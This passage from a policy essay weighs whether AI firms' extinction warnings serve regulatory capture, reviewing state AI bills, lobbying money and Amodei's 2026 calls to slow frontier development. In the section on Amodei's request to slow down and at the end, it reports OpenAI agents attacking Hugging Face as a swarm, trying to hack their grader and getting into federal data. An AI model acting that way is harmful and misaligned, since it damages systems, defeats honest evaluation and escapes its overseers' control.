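Parts of the history do not fit this claim. The Obama White House's main report on AI, from October 2016, described a scenario in which humans could be "extinct at worst", although officials concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy. The non-profit Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, and its best-known signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. AlgorithmWatch dates von der Leyen's push to weaken the AI Act to a few months after her speech, but the Commission proposed its delays more than two years after the speech, and they did not cover the rules on the most powerful models.

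In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe divert the public's attention from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. Such warnings could still crowd out other subjects in a cabinet, where time is more limited.

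The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that companies use "existential" risk and a supposed arms race with China to take over the public's decision about how much danger is acceptable (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). The paper contrasts this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. No government has set a comparable figure for frontier AI, and even the EU's Code of Practice lets developers propose their own limit.

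Critics who favour open models and light regulation accuse AI companies of wanting strict rules. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team, said some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. Two years later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was answering an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said people should stop pretending that AI could not threaten humanity. Clark called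 the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

These critics also have interests. Meta gave away its models' weights, a practice that strict rules might have stopped. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles. It asked the same about Anthropic, which was expressing fear of AI while raising billions to build it.

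If Sacks is right, we should expect companies to push for expensive rules that small rivals cannot meet, whereas if AI Now is right, we should expect them to push for weak rules that leave the important decisions to the companies.

### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A regulator can keep out newcomers, which companies find hard to do alone. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline into the American market since 1938. If his theory applies to AI, one possible sign of company influence would be support for licensing rules that keep out new competitors.

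Stigler's theory does not explain why voters put up with such rules. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, gave an answer based on laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the stores are closed. Politicians can quote the Baptists in public while the bootleggers help pay for the campaign. In a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen cast worried researchers as the Baptists and AI chief executives as the bootleggers.

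The comparison to Baptists and bootleggers doesn't establish that concern about AI is insincere or unfounded. In Yandle's example, the Baptists sincerely support Sunday closing laws, which may reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers profit from them. DuPont stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol, but CFCs did destroy ozone. In AI, the same person can also both believe the risk is real and profit from regulation.

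Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars alleged regulatory capture too easily, so they set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest is, in a form that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss add that industries can capture policy by weakening rules as well as by using them to block competitors.

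One disputable starting assumption about AI is that outside testing of the most capable models would benefit the public and place little burden on small developers. Someone who thinks these models are harmless would reject that assumption and judge the following episodes differently.

### From licences to disclosure

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Nine days later, Microsoft supported licences for the most capable models. These proposals are the best evidence for Sacks's version, because a licence is the kind of barrier Stigler described. But OpenAI wrote that same month that developers below a high threshold should need neither licences nor audits, which would have exempted most of its smaller rivals at the time.

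OpenAI was less keen on regulation in private. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published a 2022 document in which the company urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. American lawmakers never created the licences, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The reversal counts against sincerity on the persistence test, but also against a long-term plan to shut out competitors. It suggests that the company adapts to whoever is in power.

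Since Congress had passed no AI safety law, the fight moved to the states.

| Bill | Main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, the ability to shut models down, liability for disasters | Asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Endorsed it | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Newsom signed it |
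| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to SB 53 after amendment | Supported the final version | Supported the final version | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after weakening it |

Companies got weaker rules each time. Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove from SB 1047 most of the state's power to act before a disaster, and they largely agreed. Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the changes. Hochul's amendments cut the largest fine in the New York bill from $30 million to $3 million. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because a law aimed only at the most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Many academics and start-up founders also opposed the bill, so the companies' lobbying was not the only plausible cause of the veto.

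SB 53 is a poor barrier to entry. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company just above that threshold would spend about 1 percent of its revenue on it, while smaller companies would be exempt. Sacks could reply that start-ups have to plan for a growing number of state laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly for this reason. Anthropic opposed the ban, which included no federal rules to replace the state laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one.

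Most of the political money went to the side opposing strict AI laws. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

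For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might achieve it. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy and 10 influence over academics. The study recorded the opinions of a small sample, so it could not show that capture had happened. But the state bills and election spending of the next two years fit the experts' main fear better than they fit a plan to block competitors with strict rules.

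By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture is fairly strong where companies weakened safety laws, if outside testing is in the public interest. The case that they used fear to win rules only they could meet is weak, because the United States has no such rules. AI Now's prediction of weak rules seems more accurate. But the evidence does not show that talk of extinction produced weak rules, because many of those who fought hardest against safety laws, including Andreessen and LeCun, dismissed the danger.

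Industry figures also warned that China could win the AI race. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen called a Chinese victory in AI "the single greatest risk". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The US government acted on this fear far more readily than on the fear of extinction. Companies did not invent it either, since Jake Sullivan had announced in 2022 that the US aimed for the largest possible lead in chips.

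### Who pays the advisers

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying AI policy fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation itself had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. That December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped shape the reporting rules in Biden's order and had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year. Open Philanthropy also paid for the launch of CSET, the Georgetown centre that classified costly signals for AI.

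Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to fund AI advisers in Senate offices through a scientific association's fellowships.

A critic can reasonably call this influence. A senator who has a free adviser on pathogens but none on the software that decides welfare claims will probably hold more hearings on pathogens. But funding does not show that the adviser's belief is false or insincere. Foundations choose people who already agree with them, and Open Philanthropy was worried about advanced AI for several years before Anthropic existed. Advice that went against the funder's financial interests would be better evidence of sincerity. The reporting rules are a small example, since they applied first to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

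The funding tells us more about who defined the risk than about whether officials were sincere. Officials who learned about AI from a small group of funders and laboratories could have sincerely adopted their priorities, much as Chinese officials may have adopted their own scientists' concern. Kayser-Bril observed that politicians changed their vocabulary in 2023, which supports this explanation better than it supports a corporate plot.

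### Amodei's request to slow down

AI companies rarely want to slow down, but on 12 September 2026 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors. The other was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer had acted as a swarm, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

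He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

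In the essay, Amodei also called for measures against China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he wanted the American government to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machinery to Chinese buyers, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that such steps would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

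Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese developers, who would otherwise overtake them and take the same risks less carefully. A wider lead would therefore allow a longer delay. Roussel and colleagues' race model gives this some support. But Amodei would need to use the lead for safety, and a government that values the lead for other reasons may refuse, as Trump did in May.

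Bauschard mainly objects that Amodei treats AI as something that might escape human control, but assumes it will be a controllable weapon when discussing China. The objection has some merit, but both dangers can be real at different times or for different systems, and a government that does not know which to expect has reason to guard against both.

The simpler, commercial objection is that chip controls would hold back developers whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, told Global Times that this was why Amodei wanted them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the essay made the case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, similarly accuses the company of using export controls to justify rules that would entrench its own position. Global Times has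 its own reasons to discredit the controls, but Anthropic still has a conflict of interest. Amodei even presents it as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic could send them away, while banks are required by law to accept supervisors in their offices. Karpf also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, an energy company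 whose fraud the firm failed to stop.

Amodei had already answered the general charge in August, after Sacks repeated it. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue or training costs (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). SB 53 fits that description. But his reply doesn't address the worry about the September plan, that the leading companies would agree among themselves how fast to go while one of them was ahead.

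Anthropic's earlier position is some evidence against a purely commercial motive. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Anthropic was behind OpenAI and could have used those months to catch up, but it did not support the pause. Amodei now writes that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. A critic can still note that he changed his mind when a slowdown would help preserve his company's position.

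### What restraint has cost Anthropic

In 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control, and that it had given up significant short-term revenue to do so. Giving up that revenue is evidence of concern about China more than about AI itself. Anthropic's support for safety laws also hurt it politically. Semafor reported in December 2025 that the Trump administration saw the company as a drag on American efforts to stay ahead of China.

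The actions of November 2026 more directly address the danger Amodei describes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, and reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. It also announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable ones.

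Six weeks matter in an industry where a competitor can take the lead within a month. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The net cost to Anthropic is also hard to calculate. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and according to Fortune, the company blamed an operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Delaying a large training run could leave more computing for paying customers. A reputation for caution may also attract business and staff, as Amodei argues when he describes a "race to the top".

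The pause in releases is probably the more expensive of the two, because customers can switch to OpenAI or Google. It would be much better evidence of sincerity if a rival overtook Anthropic and the company still waited for its filters. At present, Anthropic is giving up part of its lead. That is more than Altman gave up when he asked for licences in 2023, but less than the essay's forecast of disaster within a year would seem to justify.

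Governments did not simply repeat what Amodei told them. Two days after his September essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and China's commerce ministry described the essay as proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. The US government's tone changed later that month, after reports that OpenAI's agents had got into federal data. That evidence also came from an AI company's conduct, but it seems unlikely to have been part of a lobbying plan.
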